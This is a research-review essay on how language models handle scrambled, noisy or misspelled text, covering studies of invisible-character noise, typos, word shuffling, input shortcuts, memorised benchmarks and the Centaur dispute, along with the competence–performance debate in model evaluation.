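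It is unclear why results on the two tests differed for reversed text in particular. Only the restoration prompt mentioned the scrambling, so a model solving a problem had to notice the reversal and work out the rule by itself. Restoration also requires the model to write out the text, so it can use the words it has already written to work out the next one. A less interesting possibility is that the program also reversed the numerals, which would ruin a maths problem but leave most words of its restoration correct. Repeating the test without reversing the numerals would show whether this was the cause.

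The same texts were hard on both tests, but the tests led to different estimates of how much a model can do with a hard text. Anyone who saw only GPT-3.5 Turbo's restoration scores would have badly overestimated its ability to solve the same problems.

### Rewriting and solving, problem by problem

Zhuo and colleagues sorted responses one by one, so their results can show whether a model solves the same problems it rewrites correctly, which averages can't. When an invisible character followed every character of a problem, Qwen3-30B solved 93 percent of the problems it had rewritten correctly, compared with about 30 percent of the others. However, the problems it rewrote correctly may have been easier, and two further results from the study suggest they were.

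The first concerns length. Zhuo and colleagues put irrelevant background sentences in front of the problems, in introductions of three lengths. On clean text, accuracy stayed between 93 and 94 percent. With the invisible characters added, it fell from 43.4 percent without an introduction to 37.0, 28.9 and 5.2 percent as the introduction grew longer. The arithmetic was the same throughout, so longer noisy text is harder for the model to use whatever the problem. A short problem is therefore likely to be both easier to copy without mistakes and easier to solve.

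The effect of asking for a rewrite points the same way. When the researchers told the model to remove the meaningless characters first, the share of problems it rewrote correctly rose from 22.4 to 82.2 percent, but its accuracy on correctly rewritten problems dropped from 93 to 76 percent. Suppose it did as well as before on the problems it had already been rewriting correctly. Its accuracy on the newly rewritten ones would then be

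(62.7 − 20.9) ÷ (82.2 − 22.4) = 41.8 ÷ 59.8 ≈ 70 percent,

where 62.7 and 20.9 are the percentages of all problems that it both rewrote correctly and solved, with and without the instruction. The problems it had rewritten without being asked were apparently the easy ones.

The instruction also provides much better evidence that rewriting helps, because the model answered the same problems with and without it. Easier problems therefore cannot explain why its accuracy rose from 43.4 to 66.0 percent, or to 78.8 percent with a worked example. Zhuo and colleagues found that 158 problems, about 12 percent of the total, went from a wrong answer without a rewrite to a correct answer with a correct rewrite when the prompt included the instruction. With the worked example, 196 did.

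The instruction also revealed that the text contained noise. A prompt that mentioned the noise but forbade rewriting it would show how much of the 22.6 points comes from that hint alone.

Rewriting also helps much less when the model can barely read the text. With two invisible characters after each visible one, accuracy was 4.7 percent without the instruction and 9.5 percent with it. Adding the worked example raised it to 20.8 percent. With three invisible characters, accuracy was only 8.5 percent even with the worked example.

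Another of their experiments shows that the drop in accuracy came mostly from the noise, not from splitting words into single letters. When the researchers gave Qwen3-30B each problem one letter at a time, without added characters, it solved 91.4 percent, compared with 94.1 percent for normal text.

### Scores of newer models

Stronger models cope far better with invisible characters. With three invisible characters after every visible one, DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model that reasons at length before it answers, solved 70.6 percent of the GSM8K problems in the same study, down from 94.4 percent on clean text. Qwen3-30B solved between 2 and 3 percent, even with extended reasoning turned on. The later version of the study, *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports that many models also keep notable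 performance when the letters of nearly every word are shuffled, which makes the text almost unreadable for people.

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that even a few typing errors noticeably affect newer models. The team altered one letter in 10 percent of the words, either replacing it with one from a neighbouring key or swapping it with the letter beside it. They tested the models on BoolQ, GSM8K and two multiple-choice sets, PIQA, which covers everyday physical knowledge, and HellaSwag, which covers the likely continuation of a passage. The table gives average accuracy over all four.

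| Model | Clean | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |

GPT-5.4 is the newest model in any of these experiments, though OpenAI has released others since. Without reasoning, it started with slightly higher accuracy than GPT-4o and lost about as much. With reasoning, it lost more. This is surprising because extended reasoning had helped Qwen3-30B when a single invisible character followed each letter, raising its score from 43.4 to 57.5 percent.

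The losses on GSM8K are strangely large compared with the earlier results, since much lighter damage to the text lowered accuracy more. When Yu and colleagues shuffled the inner letters of every word, Llama-3.1-8B kept 70 percent of its clean accuracy. When Zhu and colleagues swapped two letters in one word out of ten, the same model kept only 60 percent, falling from 69.8 to 42.0.

The most likely reason is the numbers in the problems. Zhu and colleagues report that numeric tokens dominate the failures on GSM8K. Their description of the corruptions makes no exception for numerals, whereas numerals stay intact in Yu and colleagues' letter-shuffled examples. Once a swap changes a number, no reader can recover the original problem. The losses fit this explanation. Swaps did less harm than wrong keys to all four of the smaller open models on BoolQ, but considerably more on GSM8K. However, in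 a separate comparison on 500 GSM8K problems with the same share of damaged words, Llama-3.1-8B lost only 1 point to swaps and 5 to wrong keys, compared with 28 and 18 in the main experiment. Because these results differ so much, it would be unwise to rely on any one GSM8K figure.

Altered numbers cannot explain all of the losses, however. Qwen3.5-9B also lost about 17 points on PIQA, where few answers depend on a number, so light damage to ordinary words evidently still lowers a recent small model's score substantially.

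Zhu and colleagues attribute the losses to the fragments into which a tokenizer splits a misspelled word. They padded some prompts with harmless extra words to match the length of the misspelled ones. The padding lowered performance less than wrong keystrokes did, so length alone is not the cause. But a misspelled word is both fragmented and wrong, and to separate the two effects they would have to split correctly spelled words. Zhuo and colleagues did this by feeding models single letters. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 82.8 to 69.6 percent, so fragmentation matters for this model, while most of the larger models lost less than 10 points.

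Rewriting the text had greatly helped Qwen3-30B, but Zhu and colleagues found that spell-checking, step-by-step reasoning and having a model repair the text first did not consistently restore accuracy. The results probably differ because the kinds of damage differ. Invisible characters leave every original letter and digit in place, so a perfect rewrite is always possible. After a wrong key or a swap, a spell-checker may pick the wrong word, and it cannot detect that a number has changed.

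## Right answers that do not show the text was understood

Corrupting a text does not always lower a model's score. GPT-4o answered 91.3 percent of BoolQ's yes-or-no questions correctly with clean passages and 93.5 percent when the letters at the ends of words were scrambled. Yu and colleagues call such gains "misleadingly optimistic". They take the gains as a sign that models process text statistically and not as human readers do, because scrambling usually makes a text harder for people.

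Damaging a passage can hardly help anyone understand it, so if the gains are real, at least some of the right answers must have come from something other than understanding the passage. But a two-point gain has several possible causes.

### The gains on BoolQ

The largest gain, 2.2 points, is about 26 of the 1,200 questions and is hard to attribute to chance alone. GPT-4o's average gain across the eleven kinds of reordering is only about one point, or 12 questions. A score near 91 percent on 1,200 questions has a standard error of about 0.8 points, but both scores come from the same questions, so the uncertainty of the difference depends on how many answers changed. If 40 answers went from wrong to right and 28 from right to wrong, the net gain of 12 would be about one and a half standard errors, which chance could plausibly produce.

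Of the 88 scores for reordered passages, 20 are above the model's clean score, and 10 of those belong to GPT-4o. These ten scores are all compared with the same clean score, so they are not independent evidence. If GPT-4o happened to miss a dozen clean questions that it would normally get right, nearly every scrambled version would look like an improvement. Yu and colleagues averaged three runs, but they set the randomness of GPT-4o's token choices to zero, so repeating the test would do little to correct those errors.

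Their summary also doesn't match their table. They report that rearranging sentences raised BoolQ accuracy by 0.7 percent on average, but the 24 scores in the table show an average fall of 0.5 points, nearly all of it due to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The clean scores of two models are also uncertain, because one table lists 88.5 percent for Gemma-2-9B and 89.3 percent for Gemma-2-27B, and another swaps them. The difference of 0.8 points is about as large as many of the gains, though correcting the swap would remove only one of the 20 gains.

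The yes-or-no format matters more. On SQuAD, where the answers are phrases, every kind of reordering lowered GPT-4o's score.

| Passage given to GPT-4o | BoolQ (yes or no) | SQuAD (phrase) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.3% | 88.0% |
| Ends of words rearranged | 93.5% | 81.0% |
| Letters reversed | 92.7% | 77.6% |
| Word order reversed | 91.8% | 70.0% |
| Sentences shuffled | 92.2% | 86.8% |

A vague idea of the passage may be enough to answer a yes-or-no question, whereas a SQuAD answer has to match a particular phrase. Part of the drop in SQuAD score may come from misspelling the phrase or copying too much text, but the contrast between the yes-or-no and SQuAD results makes it unlikely that scrambling helps GPT-4o read.

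Strong models may already know many of the BoolQ answers. One question is whether all bacteria have peptidoglycan, a mesh of sugars and amino acids, in their cell walls. According to the passage, "most bacteria" do, so the correct answer is no. Prior knowledge might even produce a small gain if a model relies on it more when the passage is hard to read and it happens to be a better guide to the answer. This is a guess, but removing the passages would test it. If GPT-4o still scored about 92 percent without them, the scrambled passages would have contributed nothing to its score.

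A gain of this kind would not distinguish models from people, since a microbiologist could also answer the question when given a badly corrupted passage. The BoolQ results are a good reason to doubt that high BoolQ scores show reading, but they give little support for conclusions about how models process language.

### Right answers from shuffled words

Some of the clearest evidence that a model can do a language task without using the whole sentence comes from models that are now obsolete. In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) used a task in which a model classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one pair, the first sentence describes boats within feet of fashionable bars and restaurants, and the second states that there are boats close to bars and restaurants. RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, correctly answered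 that the second follows from the first, and it gave the same answer when the words of both sentences were in random order.

The team made 100 shuffled versions of each pair, leaving no word in its original position. For 98.7 percent of the pairs, RoBERTa gave the right answer to at least one version. This figure is not an accuracy rate. A program that guessed at random among three answers would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 attempts.

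The averages are more informative. RoBERTa got 90.6 percent of the normal pairs right, and for those pairs it also got an average of 70.7 percent of the shuffled versions right. For pairs it got wrong in their normal order but right in at least one shuffled version, the average was 38.3 percent. These figures imply an accuracy of about 67 percent on shuffled sentences, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Shuffling lowered RoBERTa's accuracy considerably, but it could still answer most questions without the original word order.

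Sinha and colleagues also gave 200 shuffled pairs to two experts on the task, who got 58 and 38 percent right. They conclude that the model behaves unlike people. But the comparison favours the model, because the team chose only shuffled pairs that RoBERTa had answered correctly, which guaranteed it a score of 100 percent. The better expert got 65 percent right on the half of the sample that RoBERTa had also answered correctly in normal order. That is not far below RoBERTa's average of 71 percent for such pairs, although the selected shuffles may have been easier than most.

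Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, show how much depends on the task. They trained three BERT-type models on tasks from GLUE, a collection of language tests, and kept only examples the models got right, balanced so that guessing would score 50 percent. Then they shuffled the words of one sentence in each example.

On five of the six tasks with two possible answers, the models still got between 76 and 89 percent right when the words were shuffled. In sentiment analysis, for example, the word "thrilling" is enough to mark a film review as positive wherever it appears. On the sixth task, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, accuracy fell to 51 percent. The models labelled most of the shuffled sentences unacceptable, which was reasonable but counted as an error whenever the original sentence was grammatical. So the same kinds of model could detect word order when the task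 was about grammar, but mostly did not use it on the other tasks.

Sinha and colleagues changed this by training RoBERTa to be as uncertain as possible about shuffled sentences. The share of pairs with at least one accepted shuffle fell from 98 to 33 percent, while accuracy on normal sentences stayed at about 91 percent. Ordinary training had not required the model to treat shuffled sentences differently from normal ones.

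Results for recent models are harder to summarize. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) reports an experiment on AIME 2025, a set of difficult competition problems, in which the researchers corrupted the written reasoning but not the questions. Models retained between 62 and 90 percent of their performance when the words of the reasoning were shuffled, but at most 2.7 percent when they were replaced with random words. However, written reasoning often contains the answer, and a model can pick out a number from shuffled words without following the argument.

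Other results, however, show that models can be sensitive to order. *The Order Effect* (2025) found that reordering parts of the input changed the scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini even when the order did not affect the meaning, and that longer inputs were usually more affected. GPT-4o also did much worse on maths problems when their words were shuffled, which shows that it needs word order when the meaning of the problem depends on it.

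### Right answers from part of the input

A model may also answer correctly without seeing the whole example. In 2018, Divyansh Kaushik and Zachary Lipton trained reading-comprehension models on examples missing either the passage or the question. On bAbI, a set of twenty simple reasoning tasks about short stories, models given only the story scored above 50 percent on 14 tasks. Models did less well on incomplete examples from SQuAD, which is a further reason to trust it more than BoolQ.

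In 2024, Nishant Balepur and colleagues gave four large language models the answer choices of multiple-choice questions but hid the questions. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, accuracy was higher than it would have been by always giving the most common answer. Memorisation alone did not seem to explain this, and the models could sometimes infer the hidden question from the choices. That takes some skill, but it is not comprehension of the question, because the models were never shown it.

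Most tests with scrambled passages invite this, which is how GPT-4 could score 62 percent on news questions without a readable passage.

### Right answers from memory

Public test items often end up in training data, where a model can learn them together with their answers. In 2025, Mingqi Wu and colleagues gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60 percent of each problem in MATH-500, a popular benchmark. The model completed more than half of the problems word for word and answered about as many correctly. It could complete almost none of the problems published after its release.

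A model that has memorised a problem well enough to fill in the missing 40 percent might also restore a scrambled version perfectly from memory, so restoration tests also need to control for memorisation.

### The dispute over Centaur

The same doubts arose on a larger scale over Centaur, a model of human behaviour presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025). The researchers further trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of more than 10 million choices that 60,000 people made in 160 psychological experiments. Each record is a text with the instructions, what the participant saw, and which key the participant pressed, and Centaur is meant to predict the next key.

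Each model's score is its negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person actually made. Lower scores are better. On participants left out of the training data, Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training 0.58, and existing cognitive models, each built for a particular kind of experiment, 0.56. A score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of 64 percent for the actual choice, and 0.56 to 57 percent. Centaur also did better than Llama when the experiment had a new cover story, a third option, or an entirely new subject (logical reasoning).

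In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu found that Centaur outperformed the specialised models even without any description of the task, by exploiting patterns in people's successive choices. People tend to repeat a choice or alternate between options, and a model can use that tendency to predict the next choice without knowing what the options are.

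In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) took the four tasks that Centaur predicted best and removed the instructions, removed everything except the keys pressed, or replaced the instructions with a rule to output J every time. With no instructions or with the J rule, Centaur still predicted human choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. With only the keys, it did so on two. They conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

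The false rule is weaker evidence than it seems, because Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to predict what a participant does, not to obey the prompt. If the record shows a participant pressing other keys despite the rule, a reader who understood every word should predict that the participant will keep ignoring it.

Removing the instructions is not decisive either, because the rest of the record reveals much of the task. In one of the four tasks, participants decide which trees to plant in two gardens. The record of each round lists the tree and the garden, the key the participant pressed, the points earned, and the points that planting the tree would have earned. A reader could guess the aim of the game from a few such rounds.

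The result with only the keys is the most damaging because it shows that, on some tasks, a model can beat the specialised models without any information about the task. Beating them is therefore not in itself evidence that a model understands the task. But Liu and Ding also found that Centaur did significantly better on every task with the complete text, so it was using more than the keys.

Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* made the critique sound stronger than it was. The article gave the false instruction as "Please choose option A", but the actual instruction concerned the letter J. It also reported that Centaur kept choosing the correct answers, but Liu and Ding scored agreement with people's choices, whether or not those choices were correct. Binz and colleagues had not answered the outlet's questions before publication. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute,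 who took part in neither study, told Live Science that four tasks could not refute the whole approach but were enough to shift the burden of proof.

The most thorough test so far comes from researchers outside both camps. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained smaller models on the same data and removed parts of the text in stages. They report how much predictive information each model retained:

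R = (ln k − L_reduced) ÷ (ln k − L_full)

Here k is the number of options, each L is a negative log-likelihood, and ln k is the score of a model that gives every option the same probability. With two options, ln k is 0.69, so a model whose score worsened from 0.44 to 0.48 would retain 0.84. The table averages eight models over 27 experiments.

| What the model could read | Information retained |
|---|---|
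| Everything | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| Vague placeholders for what participants saw and the results they got | −0.12 |
| Only the past choices and a list of possible keys | −0.26 |

The placeholders, such as "a shape" or "some points", kept the layout of each round but removed its content. If the models had relied only on past choices or the layout, they would have kept most of their accuracy. Oh and Gobet also confirm the critics' observation that instructions matter little. Xie and Zhu's finding that models can succeed from choices alone holds for the two sequential tasks they examined, but not on average.

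Some of the drop may reflect strange input rather than missing content. Missing information alone should lower a model's score only to about zero. A negative score means the model is making confident but wrong predictions, which suggests that the unfamiliar placeholders disrupted its predictions. The models tested were also smaller ones, not Centaur itself. Even so, it now looks unlikely that such models ignore the task altogether, at least across a wide range of experiments.

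A model that predicts people's choices well may still imitate a participant poorly. When predicting, Centaur is given what a real person did up to that point. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) let it play by itself, and in some runs it never adapted after the rewards switched from one option to the other. Binz and colleagues had also run simulations of this kind, in which Centaur earned about as much as people in a game with two slot machines (54.1 against 52.8 points).

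### Changing the word that decides the answer

Each of the three routes has a control that blocks it, but none of the usual controls blocks all three. New test items prevent models from answering from memory, which is why Cao and colleagues used recent news. This protection lasts only for a time, because developers may have trained newer models on the news of 2023. New items also do not stop a model from answering from the question and the choices alone. Replacing the letters of the passage with random ones measures how often that happens, but it does not show whether a model that did use the passage understood it or only matched a word or two.

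A better control is to change one word that decides the answer. In the passage about peptidoglycan, an experimenter could replace "most bacteria" with "all bacteria" and keep the same question, which changes the right answer from no to yes. The experimenter then scrambles both versions and gives credit only when the model answers both correctly, much as the stricter theory-of-mind tests did with altered stories. A model that answers from memory or from the question alone will give the same answer twice, so it will get half of the answers right but none of the pairs. Random guessing would get a quarter of the pairs right.

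Shuffling inner letters would leave "all" intact because it has only three letters, so the test would be easier than it looks. A model may also read "all bacteria" correctly and still answer no because the passage contradicts what it learned in training. The prompt that Yu and colleagues used does ask for an answer based on the passage, but passages about invented species would avoid this conflict. If the two versions differ only in who did what to whom, the experimenter cannot also shuffle the words, because that would erase the difference.

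Pham and colleagues came close to this control when they swapped two nouns at random. One question about how smoking marijuana can give you lung cancer became "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?" On the five tasks where the models had still done well after the words were shuffled, they kept between 86 and 98 percent of their answers. The highest figure is for sentiment analysis, where keeping the answer is usually right because swapping two nouns seldom turns praise into criticism. The models kept 87 percent of their answers when deciding whether two questions have the same meaning, which is harder to excuse. The swaps were random, so nobody knows how many of the right answers changed, and a decisive-word test has to establish that in advance.

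### Reading closely enough

A model that answers from shuffled words can reasonably be defended, because language is redundant. The words "boats", "close", "bars" and "restaurants" hardly permit more than one sensible sentence, and a reader who recovers that sentence has understood it, though less directly. Sperduti and Moreo found similar redundancy in the order of letters. *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021) suggests that common language tasks need little complex information about word order. On this view, the tests are undemanding and the models are doing what is required.

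In 2002, the psychologists Fernanda Ferreira, Karl Bailey and Vittoria Ferraro argued that readers, too, often settle for an interpretation that is "good enough" for the purpose at hand. People sometimes misread a plain passive sentence when it describes something unlikely, such as a man biting a dog, because they rely on what usually happens rather than on the grammar. Yu and colleagues cite this article as evidence that scrambling hampers human comprehension. But its main argument, that people can also interpret a sentence without using everything in it, weakens the contrast they draw.

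The defence works for any item that a shallow reading can answer, but a correct answer to such an item is evidence only of a shallow reading, in a person or a model. The defence also implies that a capable reader will pay closer attention when the task demands it. The BERT-type models did so when they judged grammar, but often did not when they compared the meanings of two questions, although word order can change a question's meaning. Pham and colleagues then gave RoBERTa extra training that made it more sensitive to word order. Its scores improved on SQuAD 2.0 and on most of the GLUE tasks they tested, so word order had contained useful information that the model was not using.

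## Wrong answers that do not show an ability is missing

In tests by Cao and colleagues, Llama-2-70B failed to restore scrambled texts but could still use them to answer some questions. Linguists and psychologists have long distinguished what a system can do from what it does in a particular test, and have worked out when a failure should count as evidence that the system lacks an ability.

### Competence and performance

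*Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (Chomsky, 1965) distinguishes competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that language in real situations. Performance would directly reflect competence only in an ideal speaker who never forgot anything, lost concentration or made a slip. Real speech is full of false starts and sentences that change direction halfway, so linguists have to infer the underlying rules from imperfect evidence. Chomsky added that speakers may be wrong about their own knowledge, so their opinions about grammar may not match the grammar they use.

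*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the distinction to machines. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" usually knows the right form, whereas someone who has never learned Mandarin can't understand it because they lack the knowledge. Psychologists tell such cases apart by changing the test. Babies drop their toys, which could mean that they know nothing about gravity or that they have poor control of their hands. But they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface, which suggests that they expected the floating object to fall.

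A changed test can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, but this might only be because of the shape of their vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it safer to conclude that he lacked the ability to learn it.

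Firestone's machine examples come mostly from image recognition, where the networks have to label each image from a fixed list. Some networks label a pattern of noise "crossword puzzle", which looks absurd to people, but "black and white bars" is not on the list. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels, their choices matched the network's more often than chance would predict.

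Another of Firestone's examples is less convincing. Many networks classify a picture of a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. When researchers trained networks on images whose texture did not indicate the answer, the networks used shape instead. Firestone takes this to mean that such networks could already use shape but that their usual training did not require it. But training changes a network, so the result shows only that networks of this design can learn to use shape, not that the original ones already could. Similarly, further training on scrambled text may create the ability that researchers wanted to detect in a language model, whereas a few examples in a prompt leave the model's weights unchanged.

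### Asking a model and reading its probabilities

Researchers can test a language model without asking it a question, because it computes a probability for every possible next token. Hu and Levy (2023) compared this method with prompting in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. To test whether a model has learned that verbs agree with their subjects, a researcher can give it "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is". The researcher can instead quote the fragment and ask which word is most likely to come next, but then the model also has to interpret the question and report its own prediction.

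Hu and Levy tested three versions of Google's Flan-T5 and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 generations. The models had to predict the last word of a sentence, choose between continuations such as "the arrow" and "the interview" after "The archer released", and judge whether sentences were good English. Reading the models' probabilities nearly always gave better results than asking them questions. The two methods agreed less as the task and the wording of the question moved further from plain word prediction. A wrong answer to a question about grammar is therefore poor evidence that the model has not learned the grammar, much as Chomsky warned about speakers' reports.

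One paper suggests that a model's competence lies in the probabilities it gives to sentences, and its performance in how it responds to prompts. This distinction is useful in practice but too simple as a definition, because probabilities also depend on the preceding text, and a model may favour a word because it is common. Measuring probabilities also requires access that companies often withhold. Two days before a conference accepted the paper, OpenAI stopped letting users obtain the probabilities of arbitrary tokens from one of its models.

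*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a false-belief test in which a base model (trained only to continue text) could not answer in the required format. Such a model may still give a higher probability to the correct ending of the story than to an incorrect one.

### Extra demands and smaller models

A task demand is a feature of a test that causes difficulty unrelated to the ability being tested. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) distinguish task demands from ordinary difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, but the test still measures arithmetic. Putting the same sum into a story adds a task demand, because the reader must also understand the story.

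Researchers gave 13 open models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, two versions of each test. In one pair, the model had to continue a pattern of digits, and the researchers either had it write the digits or compared the probabilities it gave to listed answers. Another pair used trick questions. For example, if a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, the coat costs $1.50, although $3 is tempting. The remaining pairs tested word prediction and grammar, either by asking the model or by reading its probabilities.

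For the tests scored by accuracy, they measured the gap in log odds:

demand gap = ln(p_low ÷ (1 − p_low)) − ln(p_high ÷ (1 − p_high))

Here p_low is the accuracy on the version with fewer demands, and p_high the accuracy on the version with more. Models generally did better with fewer demands, and the gap was smaller for larger models. This trend was statistically significant for digit patterns, grammar and word prediction, but not for the trick questions, and the Pythia models mostly didn't show it. Hu and Frank also tested one model at ten points in its training. On digit patterns and word prediction, its ability appeared earlier with the less demanding versions.

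Guessing could produce part of this pattern. Suppose a model with no grasp of the digit patterns guesses among four listed answers and gets 25 percent right, but writes the correct digits only 1 percent of the time. Its demand gap is ln(1/3) − ln(1/99), or about 3.5. A capable model that scores 90 percent on the multiple-choice version and 80 percent on the written one has a gap of about 0.8. The weak model's larger gap would reflect the different chance levels of the two versions, not a hidden ability. The grammar tests avoid this problem because a guess is right half the time in both versions, so they are better evidence that demands can mask an ability.

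### Bias against unfamiliar abilities

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue that researchers readily suspect a model of passing a test without having the ability, as a student can by cheating, but seldom consider that it failed despite having the ability, as a student can by panicking. They call the habit of treating every failure as evidence of a missing ability "auxiliary oversight", and describe three kinds of obstacle that can make a model fail even when it has the ability.

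The first is task demands, which can also make a comparison with people unfair. In one study, people did better than models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had not. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

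A model that has an ability can also answer wrongly because its computation is limited. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it produces a word. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars, "but had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". With the same weights and the same question, it favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct "glow sticks" after more.

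Finally, one process inside a network can interfere with another. Small networks trained on a type of addition sometimes learn a general method but still give wrong answers to new sums, because memorised answers interfere with the method until further training removes them.

They also criticize "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a method unlike the human one cannot amount to a real ability. A model with a general method of adding can add, even if no person would use that method. By this standard, a model that restores "btoltes" to "bottles" differently from how people do can still restore words, provided its method also works on words the model has not seen scrambled.

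*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) argues that researchers should not excuse people's errors while counting the same errors against models. If human errors often reflect a lack of knowledge, they should also count against people when both are tested under matched conditions. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* also draws on Firestone and on Hu and Frank in its recommendations for comparing models with people.

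### When a failure should count

The linguist Roni Katzir argued in 2023 that a language model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, so its failures are failures of competence. Hu and Levy take his point to be that the model's weights and the preceding text fully determine its next-word probabilities. On this view, more time doesn't help the model, whereas a person who stumbles over a long sentence can reread it. Hu and Levy answer that models do correct errors when the prompt contains examples or when they can write out their reasoning.

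This answers Katzir's argument as stated, but a broader worry remains. If researchers take every success as evidence of an ability and blame every failure on an obstacle, no result can count against a model. The definition that Millière and Rathkopf use makes this worse, because it ties competence to what a system could do under "ideal conditions". Almost any system might meet that standard with enough hints, examples and computing time.

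Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models could complete patterns of letters about as well as people. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then found that the models did worse with a rearranged alphabet, and concluded that they lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's team replied that the new task requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a tool such as one that runs code. Millière and Rathkopf find this plausible, since people can look back at the rearranged alphabet while they count.

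The explanation that models fail because they have trouble counting, not because they can't solve the analogy, needs to be tested. An experimenter could print each letter's position beside it, which removes the counting but leaves the analogy. If the models then succeeded, counting would have been the obstacle. If they still failed, trouble with counting would not explain the failure. The help must not give away the answer, so the experimenter should also try it on problems with no consistent pattern, where it ought to make no difference. Human participants should receive the same help.

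Some failures cannot be explained even after making all reasonable allowances. Firestone describes nine image-recognition networks that researchers trained to judge relations between shapes. The networks easily learned to tell whether two shapes touched, but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. There were only two possible answers, so a restricted list of labels could not explain the result, and it is reasonable to count the failure against those networks.

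Zhuo and colleagues found a similar case when they inserted invisible characters into maths problems. With one after each visible character, a worked example greatly raised Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy. With two, the model solved 1.1 percent of the problems without help, 0.7 percent when told to remove the noise, and 3.3 percent with the worked example. DeepSeek-Chat solved 61 percent of these problems without help, so they were still readable. Another prompt might still work for Llama, but the burden of proof is now on anyone who believes one would.

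### What restoration demands besides reading

A model asked to restore a scrambled text must do at least three things that reading the text does not require: copy a whole passage without changing it, spell every word correctly, and follow an instruction that few users ever give.

Copying errors alone can lower a strict score considerably. A model that copies each word correctly 99 percent of the time will get every word of a 50-word problem right only about 60 percent of the time (0.99 to the power of 50). Misunderstanding the instruction is a less likely explanation for Llama-2-70B's failure, because worked examples helped some other models but left its restoration score at zero.

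Spelling is a more complicated case, because models can know how a word is spelled without being able to manipulate its letters. In 2024, Lukas Edman and colleagues tested this with the CUTE benchmark. Most of the models could spell out their tokens but did badly at using that knowledge to change a text, for example by inserting or swapping letters. In 2025, Omri Uzan and Yuval Pinter found in CharBench that many models also had trouble counting and locating letters. Counting errors were only weakly related to how the tokenizer had divided the word, and more strongly related to the word's length and the number of times the letter occurred.

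Developers have since replaced many of the models in both studies, and a model that can run code can count or rearrange letters with a short program, so the scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do. They are also weak evidence of whether a model can restore corrupted words. To restore "btoltes", a model only has to produce "bottles", usually as a familiar token, without moving any letters. It may therefore fail to swap two letters on request but still recognise a word with two letters swapped.

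The way the tokenizer divides text can also cause a failure by itself. When Zhuo and colleagues inserted a visible letter "A" after every character, Qwen3-30B solved only 3.2 percent of the maths problems. It solved more when they inserted two As each time, even though two As add more noise, because the tokenizer often merged a single A with a neighbouring letter. The anomaly disappeared when the researchers forced the tokenizer to treat every character as a separate token. This merging has to be removed to test whether the model can ignore irrelevant letters. But the low score is correct if the claim is about whether a product can read such text, since the tokenizer is part of the product.

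A test based on probabilities would remove most of these demands. In the bottle problem, which contains "btoltes of wtear", the experimenter would follow the scrambled text with the start of a clean copy, up to "bottles of", and compare the probabilities the model gives to "water" and "wine" as the next word. The model would not have to copy the rest of the passage or produce an answer in any format. As a control, the experimenter would repeat the test with random letters in place of "wtear", because a model may give "water" a higher probability in a problem about athletes anyway.

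Suppose the model assigns "water" eight times the probability of "wine" after the scrambled word, and twice the probability after the random letters. The scrambled letters have raised the odds by a factor of four (8 ÷ 2), which is evidence that the model used them. Both candidates begin with the same letter, so matching the first letter could not produce this result. The test cannot show that the model would restore the whole problem if asked, and it works only with models whose probabilities are available.

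### Measuring reconstruction inside a model

Internal measurements provide another kind of evidence, which does not require the model to give an answer. Wang and colleagues' semantic reconstruction score, or SemRecScore, is the cosine similarity between a model's internal vectors for a scrambled word and the original word at the same layer, or step of the network's processing. For the scrambled word, they use the vector at the last token because it can contain information from all the earlier ones.

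The researchers chose words of at least ten letters that the tokenizer treats as single tokens. They scrambled the inner letters in five steps from none to all, always in one continuous stretch, so "relationship" became "relatinioshp" at 50 percent. They also varied how many of the surrounding words they kept, also in five steps from none to all, and replaced each missing word with an underscore. The 7,556 samples came from SQuAD, and the three Llama models had 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters.

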